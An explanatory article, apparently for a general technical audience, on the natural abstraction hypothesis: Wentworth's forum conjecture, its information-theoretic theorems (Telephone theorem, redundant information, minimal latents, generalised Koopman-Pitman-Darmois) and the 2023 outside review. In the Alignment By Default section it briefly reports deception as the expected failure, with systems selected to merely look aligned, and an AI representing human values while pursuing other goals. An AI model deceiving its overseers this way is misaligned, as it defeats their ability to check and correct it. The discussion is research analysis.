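# The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: From Forum Conjecture to Natural Latents Proofs

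## What the hypothesis says and where it came from

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the world has compact high-level summaries, and that many different minds, human and artificial, will learn roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), proposed it on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

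A box of gas is a simple example. One mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ particles, and a complete description would need six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. But if the gas is near equilibrium, the temperature, the number of particles and the volume of the box are enough to work out the pressure on the walls.

The details drop out because collisions scramble them. Wentworth explained the effect with billiard balls in a May 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction, so thirty collisions multiply a small measurement error by about a billion, and the direction becomes unpredictable. Collisions don't change the gas's total energy or number of particles. These are the facts about the gas that still matter far away, meaning across many noisy intermediate steps in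 space or time.

### The three parts

On 6 April 2021 Wentworth opened a project to test the idea, with a post that broke the hypothesis into three parts. A progress report about six months later, *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, has short names for them:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself can carry all the information that is relevant far away.
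- **Human-compatibility.** These summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Minds built in many different ways, brains and AI systems alike, come to learn roughly these same summaries and to reason with them.

The claim that our universe abstracts well is an empirical claim about physics. Logic does not rule out a universe where the position of every molecule in a chair affects what happens across the room. In a set of slides, Wentworth argued that our universe must abstract well pretty often, or science would not work the way it does. That seems right, but scientists also tend to study systems they can summarise, so the success of science is a poor guide to how many systems have no good summary.

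The human-compatibility claim is also empirical, and it allows exceptions. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, brought up whales, which some biblical texts seem to class as fish. Wentworth answered that words point to clusters of similar things, and that a whale is on the edge of both the fish cluster and the mammal cluster. By contrast, if a word had no natural abstraction behind it, people who used it would keep confusing each other, because no two of them would have quite the same concept.

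The convergence claim is partly mathematical and partly empirical. A theorem could show that any agent meeting certain conditions must use certain summaries, but only observation can show that real brains and neural networks meet those conditions. In 2022, Wentworth told the AXRP podcast that the mathematics did not yet explicitly address which agents the claim covers. The framework also could not handle mathematical concepts such as groups, which he considers clearly natural.

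The same interview includes an argument based on how babies learn words. If a picture is a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures. A rule for "apple" must classify every one as an apple or not, so learning it by brute force would take on the order of 2^1,000,000 labelled examples, but a baby needs only one or two. The baby must therefore start with strong expectations about what sort of thing a word can refer to. Natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from, but so would a quirk of the human brain that all babies inherit and a machine need not share. So the example is good evidence that humans converge with one another, but weak evidence about anything else.

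Convergence is also called the universality claim. *Natural Abstractions*, an outside review from March 2023, distinguishes this claim from the redundant-information claim, which describes mathematically what natural abstractions are.

### From queries to distance, 2019 to 2021

The phrase "natural abstractions" is older than the hypothesis. Wentworth used it in *What is Abstraction?*, posted no later than 11 December 2019, when a follow-up linked to it. In this first account, an abstraction is a reduced model that can still be used to answer some set of questions ("queries") about a detailed one. For example, a street map of New York leaves out potholes and building facades but can still be used to find the shortest route to Central Park.

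Wentworth immediately saw a problem with this definition, since anything counts as a map of anything if you can choose the queries to suit the map. The definition seemed salvageable because some large sets of queries all require roughly the same information. Wentworth called these cases natural abstractions and took them to be a property of the territory rather than of whoever is asking.

Readers disputed that. One commenter imagined two friends whose only goal is to maximise the number of DNA strings with a prime MD5 hash (a number that a standard algorithm computes by scrambling the string). "Has a prime hash" is a useful concept to them, so usefulness seems to depend on what one wants. The reply in the thread was that this is true but less important than it looks, because writing DNA as a string of four letters helps with a very wide range of goals, while hashing it helps with few. This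 makes naturalness a matter of degree, which is a weaker claim than that it is a property of the world alone.

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, which Wentworth posted no later than 16 April 2020, distance does the work of choosing the queries: a summary has to answer questions about whatever is far away, and may forget the rest. *Public Static*, a tidier write-up from June 2020, sets this out with three variables. X is the thing to summarise, Z is the noisy material around it, and Y is anything beyond Z. A summary f(X) is a good abstraction if

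P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

so that someone who has only the summary predicts Y as well as someone who has every detail of X. When a person types "4+3" into a computer, what appears on the screen depends on the numbers that the processor passes along and hardly at all on the exact voltages inside it; 0.01 V and 0.02 V both count as a logical zero. An appendix to *Public Static* proves what follows when the condition holds for many parts of a system at once: parts that are far from each other are independent given their summaries. Wentworth found this version the most useful starting point for further work.

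Planning requires knowing what interventions will do, and it was already clear that a summary that predicts well can fail at this. Fluid dynamics, for instance, stops working if someone pushes every molecule in a region into one corner. Wentworth therefore weakened the requirement, so that an intervention on the summary only has to produce one of the low-level states that normally go with it.

The other complication is leakage. A commenter brought up row hammer, an attack in which a program accesses one row of computer memory so often that it flips bits in neighbouring rows. The exact charge in a memory cell should not matter outside the cell, but the attack makes it matter. So a theory for real systems has to tolerate some error and specify how much.

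### Why alignment researchers cared

People mostly care about things like trees and other people, and very little about quantum fields. They also care about things they never see. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from two possible worlds, one of which has a genocide taking place out of shot, and asks for a ranking. The person ranks the pictures about equally, despite preferring the world without the genocide. Human values are about the events in a person's model of the world, and an AI that learns only from the rankings can miss what the person values. It would help a great deal if the AI already had a matching concept.

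*Alignment By Default*, which Wentworth posted on 12 August 2020, explores how this might happen. A simulation of every molecule in a group of humans would in some sense contain their values, but nobody could point to them. The same is true of the trees in a molecule-level simulation of a forest. Yet researchers do find simple counterparts of "tree" in neural networks, sometimes a single neuron and sometimes a direction in activation space. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, and that a system with limited capacity needs such summaries to predict anything at a distance. He compared human values to a tree's branching pattern rather than to the tree itself, because they are a property of an object and come along with the concept of that object.

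Wentworth put probabilities on the steps in the post. He gave "maybe" 70% to the claim that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, end up with a simple embedding of human values. The figure covers only whether these systems represent human values, and a system can represent them perfectly well while pursuing something else.

Given that embedding, Wentworth estimated a 10–20% chance of alignment through further training on data about what humans want. Such data are always a proxy. The hope is that the system, which already has a model of human values, uses it to fit the data instead of modelling how the developers collected them. This requires data good enough to make human values a useful guide but noisy enough to hide the collection process, and Wentworth granted that it may be impossible to meet both conditions. Wentworth expected the main failure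 to be deception, including the unintended kind, in which trial and error selects systems that look as though they work.

Wentworth put the chance that the whole path would work at about 10% in the short term, which fits the product of the two steps' probabilities (7–14%). He put the long-term chance at "maybe half that", because the first aligned system would have to help align its successors, and nobody would have a sure way to check that it was itself aligned.

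These estimates are one researcher's judgements, not calculations. The 70% in *Alignment By Default* is for human values, but in a later forum comment Wentworth described it as covering the natural abstraction hypothesis together with the claim that the *inputs* to human values, the things people care about, are natural abstractions. Wentworth had by then raised it to at least 85%. Wentworth was less certain that the values themselves are natural, mainly because they vary so much between cultures.

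A separate research group saw the same appeal. Its *Convergence of abstractions* describes building a fairly simple optimiser around a world model and pointing it at the model's representation of human values. The group says this is far from a sufficient plan for safe superintelligence, but could be a key stage in one.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that most of the disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong and a well-known pessimist about AI, comes down to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Yudkowsky basically rejects. If human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's concepts, the AI cannot robustly follow instructions because it cannot represent what the words mean, and interpretability research can find only loose correlations. Wentworth would consider a 99% probability of doom reasonable in that case, but put the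 chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point at about 10–20%.

Yudkowsky replied that an AI might well have a recognisable concept of electrons, because electrons are in the environment, but expected trouble with reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. For example, an AI that has nothing like human effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". Yudkowsky counts human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to accept correction) as heavily reflective. Another commenter answered that an AI that predicts people has to model what they value, whatever its own internals are like, because their values drive their behaviour. On this view, the AI would have a concept of human values for the same reason it would have one of electrons. This looks like the better argument about representation, at least for systems that learn mostly from human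 behaviour. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's separate worry that current training methods could not robustly point an AI at the concept even if it had one.

### The information theory behind the later results

The theorems about natural abstractions use a handful of ideas from probability, and one toy example is enough for all of them. A gear turns either fast or slow, with probability one half each. Two sensors sit on different patches of its metal. Each reports the correct speed 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. (Wentworth used a gear in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, from February 2022: many little patches of metal reveal its speed, and the speed predicts how the other patches move.)

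An agent that sees only the two readings, X1 and X2, may still model the speed with a variable Λ. Λ is a **latent variable**, or latent, which means that the agent does not observe it directly but uses it to help explain the variables it does observe.

**Entropy** measures uncertainty in bits. The formula is H(Λ) = −Σ p log₂ p, where the sum runs over the possible values of Λ and p is the probability of each. Two equally likely speeds give 1 bit, eight give 3 bits, and a speed the agent is sure of gives 0.

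**Conditional entropy**, H(Λ | X1), is the average uncertainty about Λ left after the agent reads the first sensor. A reading of "fast" means the gear is 90% likely to be turning fast, and a 90/10 split has an entropy of 0.47 bits. If the sensor were right 99.9% of the time, only 0.011 bits would remain, and the reading would nearly determine the speed.

**Mutual information** is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another: I(Λ; X1) = H(Λ) − H(Λ | X1), which is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits here. It is the same in both directions. The two sensors agree with each other 82% of the time, so their mutual information is 0.32 bits.

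Two variables are **conditionally independent** given a third if someone who knows the third can learn nothing more about one from the other. An agent that knows the gear's speed can't predict sensor 2 any better by also reading sensor 1, because the sensors' errors are unrelated. Given Λ, the mutual information between the sensors falls from 0.32 bits to zero.

**KL divergence** measures how badly a distribution Q approximates the true distribution P: D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q). Suppose the agent wrongly treats the sensors as unrelated and gives each of the four possible pairs of readings a probability of 0.25. The true probabilities are 0.41 for each pair that agrees and 0.09 for each pair that disagrees. The divergence is 0.32 bits, which equals the mutual information between the sensors, because mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the one that assumes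 independence. A perfect model has a divergence of 0. The order of the two distributions matters. Modelling a 90/10 coin as fair gives a divergence of 0.53 bits per toss, while modelling a fair coin as 90/10 gives 0.74. Most of the theorems handle leakage by using KL divergence to state how many bits a system is from satisfying a condition like independence.

### Four labels

Claims about natural abstractions differ a good deal in their standing, and four labels help to keep them apart.

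- **Proved:** someone has given a complete proof from stated assumptions. Whether the world meets the assumptions is a further question.
- **Measured:** someone ran an experiment or a computation and reported the numbers, which hold for the systems they tried.
- **Withdrawn:** the people who put the claim forward took it back, usually over an error. The claim may still be true, and a new proof can restore it.
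- **Restating something known:** an equivalent result already existed, often in another field and under another name.

A result can have two labels, since a correct theorem may restate an old one. The three-part hypothesis of April 2021 has none of the labels.

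## The first theorems, 2021 to 2022: information at a distance and redundant information

By mid-2020 Wentworth had defined a good summary as one that keeps whatever information is relevant far away and may discard the rest, but he hadn't established what the surviving information looks like. A 2021 post, *The Telephone Theorem*, gave a partial answer. It is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. The words usually get garbled, but the last player might still guess the message's length, because people pass that on fairly reliably.

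### The Telephone theorem

Let M0 be the original message and M1, M2, … the versions that successive players hear. The sequence is a Markov chain, meaning each version depends on earlier ones only through the one just before it. The argument starts with the mutual information between the original and the n-th version, I(M0; Mn), and has four steps.

1. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so I(M0; Mn) never rises as n grows. (This is the data processing inequality, a standard result.)
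2. Mutual information cannot fall below zero.
3. A quantity that never rises and has a floor must approach some limit, provided it was finite to begin with.
4. Near the limit, all the remaining steps together can lose very little, so each of them must pass on almost everything that is left.

The limit can be zero, in which case nothing about the original survives. If it is above zero, the surviving information has a particular form. Suppose that one step loses nothing at all, so that I(M0; Mn) = I(M0; Mn+1). Then there are two functions, one for each message, such that

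fn(Mn) = fn+1(Mn+1) with probability 1,

and each function keeps everything that its message reveals about M0. Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. In the whispering game, the constraint could be that each message has as many words as the one before it.

The proof of this part is short. If the step from Mn to Mn+1 loses nothing, then someone who has heard Mn+1 gains nothing about M0 by also hearing Mn. The Markov property gives the same result the other way round. Both messages must therefore lead to the same prediction:

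P(M0 | Mn) = P(M0 | Mn+1)

for every pair of messages that can occur together. Now let fn be the function that turns a message into this prediction. The two predictions always agree, which is the constraint, and a prediction of M0 contains everything that the message reveals about M0. A forum note, *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, works this out for variables with finitely many values. It also proves the converse, that a step with such a constraint loses nothing.

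Suppose the message consists of two independent fair bits, one clean and one noisy. At each step, the players always copy the clean bit correctly but flip the noisy bit with probability 0.1. After n steps, the noisy bit differs from its original value with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, which approaches 1/2 as n grows.

| Steps | Clean bit: information about its original value | Noisy bit: information about its original value |
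|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 1 bit | 0.079 bits |
| 10 | 1 bit | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 1 bit | 0.0001 bits |

More careful copying only delays the loss. With an error rate of 0.01, the noisy bit carries only about 0.013 bits of information about the original message after a hundred steps. In the long run, the pair of bits carries 1 bit of information about the message, preserved by the constraint that the clean bit never changes.

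### Distance in a physical system

To apply this to the physical world, Wentworth draws the world as a causal graph, with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct influence. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside, so someone who knows the blanket can't predict the outside any better by also learning the inside. Blankets can be nested, like layers of air around a toaster, and each layer then acts as one player in the game. Since physical influences are local, the toaster's heat can reach a thermometer across the room only through all the layers in between. The air cools predictably with distance, and someone reading the thermometer can correct for that, so the noise comes from stray air currents instead.

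The layers can also be moments in time. For the box of gas in the previous section, each layer is a snapshot of all the molecules, and the constraints are that energy, molecule count and volume stay the same from one snapshot to the next. Physicists already use these three quantities to summarize a gas.

A reader of the post suggested starlight as an exception, since it seems to arrive in a single hop. Wentworth answered that starlight crosses many layers of nearly empty space, and seems to make one hop only because each layer passes on the information almost perfectly.

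The summary can depend on the direction in which the blankets are nested. On AXRP, Filan imagined a house with two directional antennas, one broadcasting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of the people inside. Blankets nested along either beam preserve the signal that beam carries. Wentworth agreed that different directions can give different abstractions. This is awkward for a theory that is supposed to give each thing one natural summary, and it partly motivated the later definitions.

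### Constraints that hold only in the limit

The section "The Big Loophole" in Wentworth's post discusses systems where no constraint ever holds exactly. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first piece, then throws the first piece away. Each copy has a random error with standard deviation σ. Repeating this process with every new piece gives 2ⁿ strings after n rounds.

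Every cut adds noise, so no single length passes unchanged from one round to the next. But the errors are independent and mostly cancel in the average, which moves by only about σ/√(2ⁿ⁺¹) from round n to round n+1, a change that shrinks towards zero. The strings at round n together give as much information about the original as one measurement with an error of σ√(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which never exceeds σ. A good deal of information therefore survives indefinitely. The average is the constraint that carries it, even though the averages of successive rounds are almost never equal.

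Later summaries of the theorem tended to omit this qualification. In a September 2021 project update, Wentworth wrote that "All information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run." An appendix to the 2023 outside review, *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions*, notes that this is wrong if it means that only exact constraints carry information to the limit. The strings are a counterexample, as Wentworth knew. The appendix predicts that many readers would miss this, especially those who had read only a summary of the theorem.

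### What the theorem does not show

Under the April 2021 hypothesis, the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The Telephone theorem does not limit the size of the summary. If every player repeats a million-word message perfectly, the theorem still holds, and the "summary" is the whole message. Wentworth nevertheless cited the theorem at one point as a reason to think that distant parts of a large system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary".

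The notation makes this slip easy. A reader could take fn for something simple, like a temperature or a length, but in the proof it is the whole conditional distribution P(M0 | Mn), which can be enormous if the original message is complicated. The reviewers therefore preferred to write the distribution out. In their version, the theorem says informally that P(M0 | Mn) and P(M0 | Mn+1) agree in the limit.

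One commenter's "uncharitable summary" of *The Telephone Theorem* was that predicting M0 from Mn only requires keeping the prediction of M0 that Mn supports, which is a tautology, and that information can't keep being lost forever. The commenter also noted that M0 stays fixed while the other end of the chain moves away, so the theorem describes what information distant layers carry about a single variable. An agent predicting many distant things from nearby ones has a different problem, and it isn't obvious how much nearby detail it can discard.

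The summary is fair to the mathematics, but it understates the use Wentworth had in mind. Computing how one region of a large system depends on a distant one means summing over a huge number of possibilities. Looking for quantities that stay equal from one layer to the next is more like solving equations, which is much easier. The theorem therefore has some value as a guide to where an algorithm should look for abstractions, even if its proof is simple.

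In the February 2022 post *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth made a stronger claim, calling the hypothesis's low-dimensionality claim "basically proven" if the post's proofs held up and the loopholes were not critical. Wentworth acknowledged in the next sentence that the post had not yet addressed the dimension of the summary. The review *Natural Abstractions* objected that the claim is about dimension, which none of the theorems address. In 2023 Wentworth conceded that the claim was too strong and attributed it to overexcitement. Conserved quantities in physics tend to be few, which had given Wentworth the intuition that deterministic constraints imply a small summary. In hindsight, Wentworth thought this was arguably not true in general.

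The reviewers' other objection is to the infinite limit. A gear's speed matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise wipes out that information long before it could reach another galaxy. If abstractions are whatever information survives over an unlimited distance, they exclude the gear's speed and almost everything else that people have words for. A theory of everyday concepts therefore needs results about finite distances. For instance, it should settle whether there are distinct levels of abstraction, with gaps between them, or whether each level changes gradually into the next.

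In the table above, the noisy bit still carries 0.32 bits after two steps, which could be useful, but the theorem describes only the limit, where none of that information remains. The theorem also gives no rate of convergence, so it provides no estimate of how far away is far enough.

Wentworth accepted this objection too. In a comment thread under *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)*, a talk from February 2022, Wentworth had already named approximations and bounds for finite versions of the theorems as a major focus. A year later, Wentworth said the finite case had turned out to be harder than expected. By then, the Telephone theorem had been the main foundation of the mathematics for about a year and a half. In May 2023, Wentworth proposed a replacement in *The Lightcone Theorem*.

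### Redundant information

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* starts from a different intuition. Someone who doesn't know what pencils are made of can find out from any of a great many pencils, and can then apply the answer to all the others. A good abstraction is information that is stored in many places at once. To make this precise, Wentworth asks what would survive if one kept erasing parts of the system and filling them in again from the rest. The procedure, called resampling, goes like this:

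1. Take a set of variables X1, …, Xn with a known joint probability distribution, and give each variable a value drawn from that distribution.
2. Pick one variable at random and throw away its value.
3. Draw a new value for it from its probability distribution given the current values of all the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a very long time.
5. See what the final values still reveal about the initial ones.

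The information that remains is the redundant information. Its amount is I(X⁰; X^∞), where X⁰ is the initial values and X^∞ is the final values.

Wentworth's first example uses the genomes of many randomly chosen people. He imagines discarding one and drawing a replacement that fits the others. At most positions, the others are all identical, so the replacement matches them. Where 10% of the others have a certain mutation, the replacement has roughly a 10% chance of getting it. After every genome has been replaced many times in this way, no individual's own sequence remains, but what human genomes have in common is preserved.

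A smaller example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, no information is lost, because someone who erases either variable can restore it from the other. But if the record is wrong 10% of the time, each redraw has a 10% chance of introducing an error, and the process behaves like the noisy bit in the whispering game. After ten redraws, the newest value carries about 0.008 bits of information about the first record.

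Statisticians know the procedure as Gibbs sampling, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. They normally want the process to lose information about its starting point as fast as possible. Wentworth is interested in the cases where it loses that information slowly or never.

If the number of variables is finite and every combination of values has some probability, however small, the process always forgets its starting state eventually. The post acknowledges this and avoids the problem by considering infinitely many variables, for which the time needed to forget can also become infinite. But the result can then depend on the order in which two limits are taken, one in the number of variables and one in the number of steps.

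For example, suppose a stick's length is measured n times, each with an error of σ. The process redraws the length from the measurements, then the measurements from the length, and so on. Each round shifts the length at random by about σ/√n, so after t rounds the total shift is about σ√(t/n). With 10,000 measurements, each with an error of 1 mm, a hundred rounds shift the length by only about 0.1 mm. Ten thousand rounds shift it by about 1 mm, and far more rounds than that erase the original length. The original length is preserved if n grows much faster than t and lost if t grows much faster than n. Wentworth was aiming for "physics-level rigor", expected the proofs to contain subtle errors, and hoped that a mathematician would sort out the limits.

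A commenter on *The Big Picture Of Alignment (Talk Part 2)* worried that resampling would erase all information when the variables follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution (the bell curve for several variables at once) and are imperfectly correlated. The commenter first thought the values would all move towards the mean. A second comment corrected this, noting that each redraw adds new noise, so the values keep their spread. With a finite number of variables, however, they still lose all dependence on their starting values.

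The corrected objection is right. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9 share about 1.2 bits of information. Every redraw multiplies the correlation with the starting point by 0.9, so about 0.09 bits are left after ten redraws and practically nothing after fifty. Wentworth didn't answer the objection directly in the thread, but the stick example partly answers it, because the stick's measurements are also imperfectly correlated Gaussians. With very many measurements, information is lost so slowly that the length is conserved for any practical number of steps. This works for a gear made of countless patches of metal but not for a handful of variables, and the definition doesn't specify how slow the loss must be.

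The definition can also count too much information as redundant. If a system contains an exact copy of each of its variables, all of its information is redundant, however trivial, because each variable can be recovered from its copy. In their appendix, the reviewers therefore suggest, like Wentworth, redrawing several variables at once, so that only information with many copies survives. Nobody had a principled way to choose how many variables to redraw.

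Another commenter asked whose probabilities the process uses. If the world is not truly random, "redraw this patch given the others" describes an observer's uncertainty, so the abstractions might depend on the observer. Wentworth told a different reader to think of everything as happening in a "God's eye" model of the world, in which agents are embedded and can usefully measure only the natural abstractions. This specifies which distribution the mathematics is about, but doesn't establish the universality claim that agents with different models of their own would end up with the same abstractions.

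### One summary for every direction

Resampling is attractive mainly because it requires no notion of distance. The Telephone theorem gives a separate summary for each way of nesting the blankets, and Wentworth argued that the information that survives resampling covers all of these summaries.

By the Telephone theorem, a quantity that travels outward through many layers can be worked out from each layer separately. If a variable in one layer is redrawn, the other layers still fix the quantity, so the new value has to be consistent with it. The quantity therefore survives every redraw and is part of the redundant information, whichever way the layers run. In the gear, the overall rotation survives, while the rattling of individual patches does not. Wentworth concluded that variables far apart in the system are independent given the redundant information.

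That conclusion needs a further result, which Wentworth called "Resampler Conserves Locality". If each variable in a system interacts directly with only a few neighbours, the result would guarantee that this remains true once the redundant information is known. Given a gear's rotation, for instance, the leftover vibration in each patch of metal would still depend directly only on the patches next to it. Wentworth sketched a proof in an appendix.

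*Natural Abstractions* repeats the argument that connects the summaries without endorsing it. The reviewers had not formalised the argument and were not sure that anyone could prove it. A commenter on the original post also noticed that it assumes a variable F containing all the redundant information. The argument does not show that F is small, and with infinitely many variables, the redundant information may be infinite.

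### Minimal latents

In December 2022 Wentworth proposed another definition, which uses latents instead of resampling. A *minimal latent* Λ* has two properties:

- Given Λ*, the variables X1, …, Xn are all independent of each other.
- For any other latent Λ with that property, Λ* tells nothing about the variables that Λ does not also tell.

Given the speed of the gear from the previous section, the two sensors are independent. They are also independent given both the speed and an irrelevant fact, such as what the mechanic had for breakfast. The second property is needed to exclude such facts.

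The informal argument that minimal latents consist of redundant information starts by leaving out one variable, Xi, and treating the rest as a latent. This is a valid latent because once all but one of the variables are known, no correlations remain. By the second property, the variables other than Xi therefore contain all the information Λ* carries about the system. This holds for every i, so the information is preserved when any one variable is erased, and it survives resampling. Since F contains everything that survives, Λ* must be a function of F.

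A minimal latent need not exist. Take the gear with two sensors that are each right 90% of the time. If a minimal latent Λ* existed, then by the argument just given, both sensors' readings would have to imply the same thing about it. But any pair of readings can occur together, including "fast" from one and "slow" from the other, so every reading would have to imply the same thing, and Λ* would be independent of each sensor. Such a variable cannot explain why the sensors agree 82% of the time, so this system has no exact minimal latent. The gear's speed comes close to being one only when there are so many sensors that leaving one out makes almost no difference.

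The reviewers write in their appendix that showing the theory isn't "empty" may require a proof that minimal latents exist in a fairly large and realistic class of systems. They also wanted a precise version of the argument that links the two definitions. But they found it promising that information at a distance and minimal latents, two plausible guesses about what a good abstraction is, both seem to be contained in redundant information. Wentworth had made a similar point about distance and redundancy. This agreement is mild evidence that the definitions describe the same thing, but it rests on informal arguments.

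### The hope for a simple form

Even a perfect definition would not make abstractions easy to compute. Consider 100 small patches of wood in a chair, each with 10 possible states. A table with the probability of every combination would have 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Wentworth hoped to use an old theorem in statistics to show that the distributions that matter for abstraction always have a simple form, which a computer could store compactly.

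A *sufficient statistic* is a summary of data that keeps all the information the data contain about an unknown quantity. Cook (2020), in *Sufficient statistic paradox*, gives the example of estimating a coin's bias, which requires only the number of flips and the number of heads. For measurements that follow a bell curve, the sample mean and variance are enough, whether there are ten measurements or ten million.

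An *exponential family* is a set of distributions that one can write in the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) · exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ).

Here θ is the unknown parameter, g(x) is a short list of features of the data, f(θ) is a list of weights for those features, h(x) is a factor that does not depend on θ, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the features are x and x², and their weights are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The features add up across independent measurements, so the totals Σx and Σx² are a sufficient statistic. Given the number of measurements, these totals contain the same information as the sample mean and variance.

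This shows that exponential families have small sufficient statistics. In the 1930s Koopman, Pitman and Darmois independently found that the converse also holds under certain conditions. If the data are independent draws from the same distribution, and a summary of fixed size is sufficient however many draws there are, then the distribution belongs to an exponential family. Cook notes that this class is quite restricted and that modern statistics deals with far richer ones.

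In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth removed the requirement that the data be independent and identically distributed. The variables need only form a sparse network, in which each one interacts directly with only a few others. If a summary of D numbers is sufficient for θ, the distribution must have the exponential form, except for the factors of a limited set of exceptional variables. There are at most D exceptional variables if the variables are independent given θ, and fewer than k²D in a network where each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket.

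For circuits built from NAND gates (simple components that are enough to build any digital computer), Wentworth took k to be 6, so the limit is 36D. If ten numbers summarised a circuit with a million variables, fewer than 360 of the variables could be exceptions. In a network where one variable is connected to nearly all the others, every variable could be an exception and the theorem would be useless.

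The proof starts from the fact that the posterior, the distribution of θ given the data, contains all the information the data carry about θ. Wentworth takes the logarithm of the ratio between the posterior probability of each value of θ and that of a fixed reference value. In a sparse network the joint probability is a product of local factors, so this logarithm is a sum of terms that each involve only a few variables. If D numbers determine the whole sum, the terms cannot all vary freely. After setting aside at most D variables and their neighbourhoods, one can write the rest as a sum of features with D components, which is the exponential form.

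Readers of *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* found two unstated conditions. The first is that the range of possible values must not depend on θ. For numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, the largest number in the sample is a sufficient statistic, yet the uniform distributions do not form an exponential family. The second came up when a reader asked what "dimension" means, since a long list of numbers can be packed into a single one. Wentworth replied that the proof assumes smooth functions, which rules out such packing, and that this assumption was hidden in a companion post. The 2023 reviewers wrote out a formal proof, with only some regularity conditions left to clarify, so the theorem counts as proved.

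The theorem was hard to connect to abstractions. It is about learning a parameter θ from data, whereas a natural abstraction lets one part of a system predict another part, with no θ involved. According to *Natural Abstractions*, Wentworth planned to put the outcome of resampling in the place of θ, with the redundant information as its sufficient statistic. The theorem would then imply that the distribution of the low-level details, given the abstraction, has an exponential form. Such distributions also have maximum entropy, which means that they are as uncertain as possible once the averages of certain features are fixed. Physicists use them to describe a gas at a known temperature.

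The maximum-entropy link requires the redundant information to be low-dimensional, which nobody had shown. It also requires the variables to form a sparse network once the outcome of resampling is known, which the locality result from February 2022 was meant to show. Wentworth collected heuristic arguments for the link in May 2022, and an update to the research plan later that year mentioned a proof. By March 2023 Wentworth had told the reviewers that this proof was wrong because the proof of the locality result was wrong. Wentworth knew of no other evidence for the link in the form stated, and put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false.

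The link therefore gets the label "withdrawn". The failure also seems to affect the resampling version of the Telephone theorem, which uses the same locality result. The claim that distant variables are independent given what survives resampling loses its proof as well, because it depends on the locality result. The argument that far-travelling quantities survive resampling doesn't depend on that result.

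A later forum post, *KPD is a weak obstruction*, questions whether the exponential form deserves so much attention. It argues that the classic theorem assumes too much independence, and that an agent can compress its data whenever its conclusions don't depend on the order in which the data arrived. But this order-independence alone doesn't guarantee a small summary, so the post also has to assume that only a limited set of averages matters for the conclusion. Wentworth's plan was missing a similar assumption of small size.

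### Which variables?

All of these definitions start from a list of variables. Resampling redraws them one at a time, conditioning on a minimal latent makes them independent, and a Markov blanket is a set of them. If a different list gives a different abstraction, the abstraction depends partly on how someone chose to describe the system.

*Natural Abstractions* illustrates the problem with two particles on a line that are always on the same side of zero. For a numerical example, suppose a coin toss places both particles near +1 or both near −1, and each then gets a small, independent random offset drawn from a bell curve. The particles' positions share about 1 bit of information, because either position reveals which side both are on. That bit is redundant, and resampling one particle at a time almost entirely preserves it.

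The centre of mass and the separation between the particles describe the same state. The centre of mass reveals the side. The separation depends only on the two offsets, which are the same kind of noise on either side, so it is independent of the centre of mass and there is no redundant information. Physicists use both descriptions, and neither is obviously the right one.

A commenter on *Abstractions as Redundant Information* raised a related worry about the pencil example. If each Xi is already "a pencil", the variables are high-level objects from the start, so someone or something must have found the concept of a pencil before the mathematics begins.

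Wentworth replied in 2023 that the local structure of the universe provides a strongly preferred way to divide it into variables. He argued that a variable mixing the states of five distant patches of space makes no sense, partly because an agent's senses do not normally mix the patches that way. One can still describe each patch in different ways, but Wentworth argued that this does no harm. A minimal latent stays the same when one re-describes a single variable. Resampling can be made insensitive to changes of description within a small group of variables by redrawing the whole group together.

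This answer deals fairly well with the two particles. If they are close together, redrawing both at once removes the shared bit under either description. If they are far apart, the centre of mass is one of the mixed variables that Wentworth rules out.

The reviewers were not convinced. They thought a physicist could reasonably describe a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, even though this change of description involves every particle at once. If a million particles are all on the same side, each particle's position contains that fact, but in the other description only the centre of mass does. Redrawing a few variables at a time cannot remove that difference. The reviewers also suspected that a change of description involving only a few variables can sometimes alter the redundant information, even if one redraws more variables than that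 at a time. And many local changes, made one after another in overlapping neighbourhoods, can add up to a change that involves the whole system.

Locality probably excludes most of the strange descriptions one could invent. But to exclude all the harmful ones, the theory would need a precise rule for which changes of description count as local, and Wentworth had not given one.

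## The 2023 outside review: which claims had theorems behind them

By early 2023, Wentworth had presented the theory in many forum posts, most of which stated their theorems and proofs informally, so a reader could easily mistake a conjecture for a result. Three researchers from outside the project, Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, reviewed the posts in *Natural Abstractions*, published in March 2023. They met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and showed him a draft.

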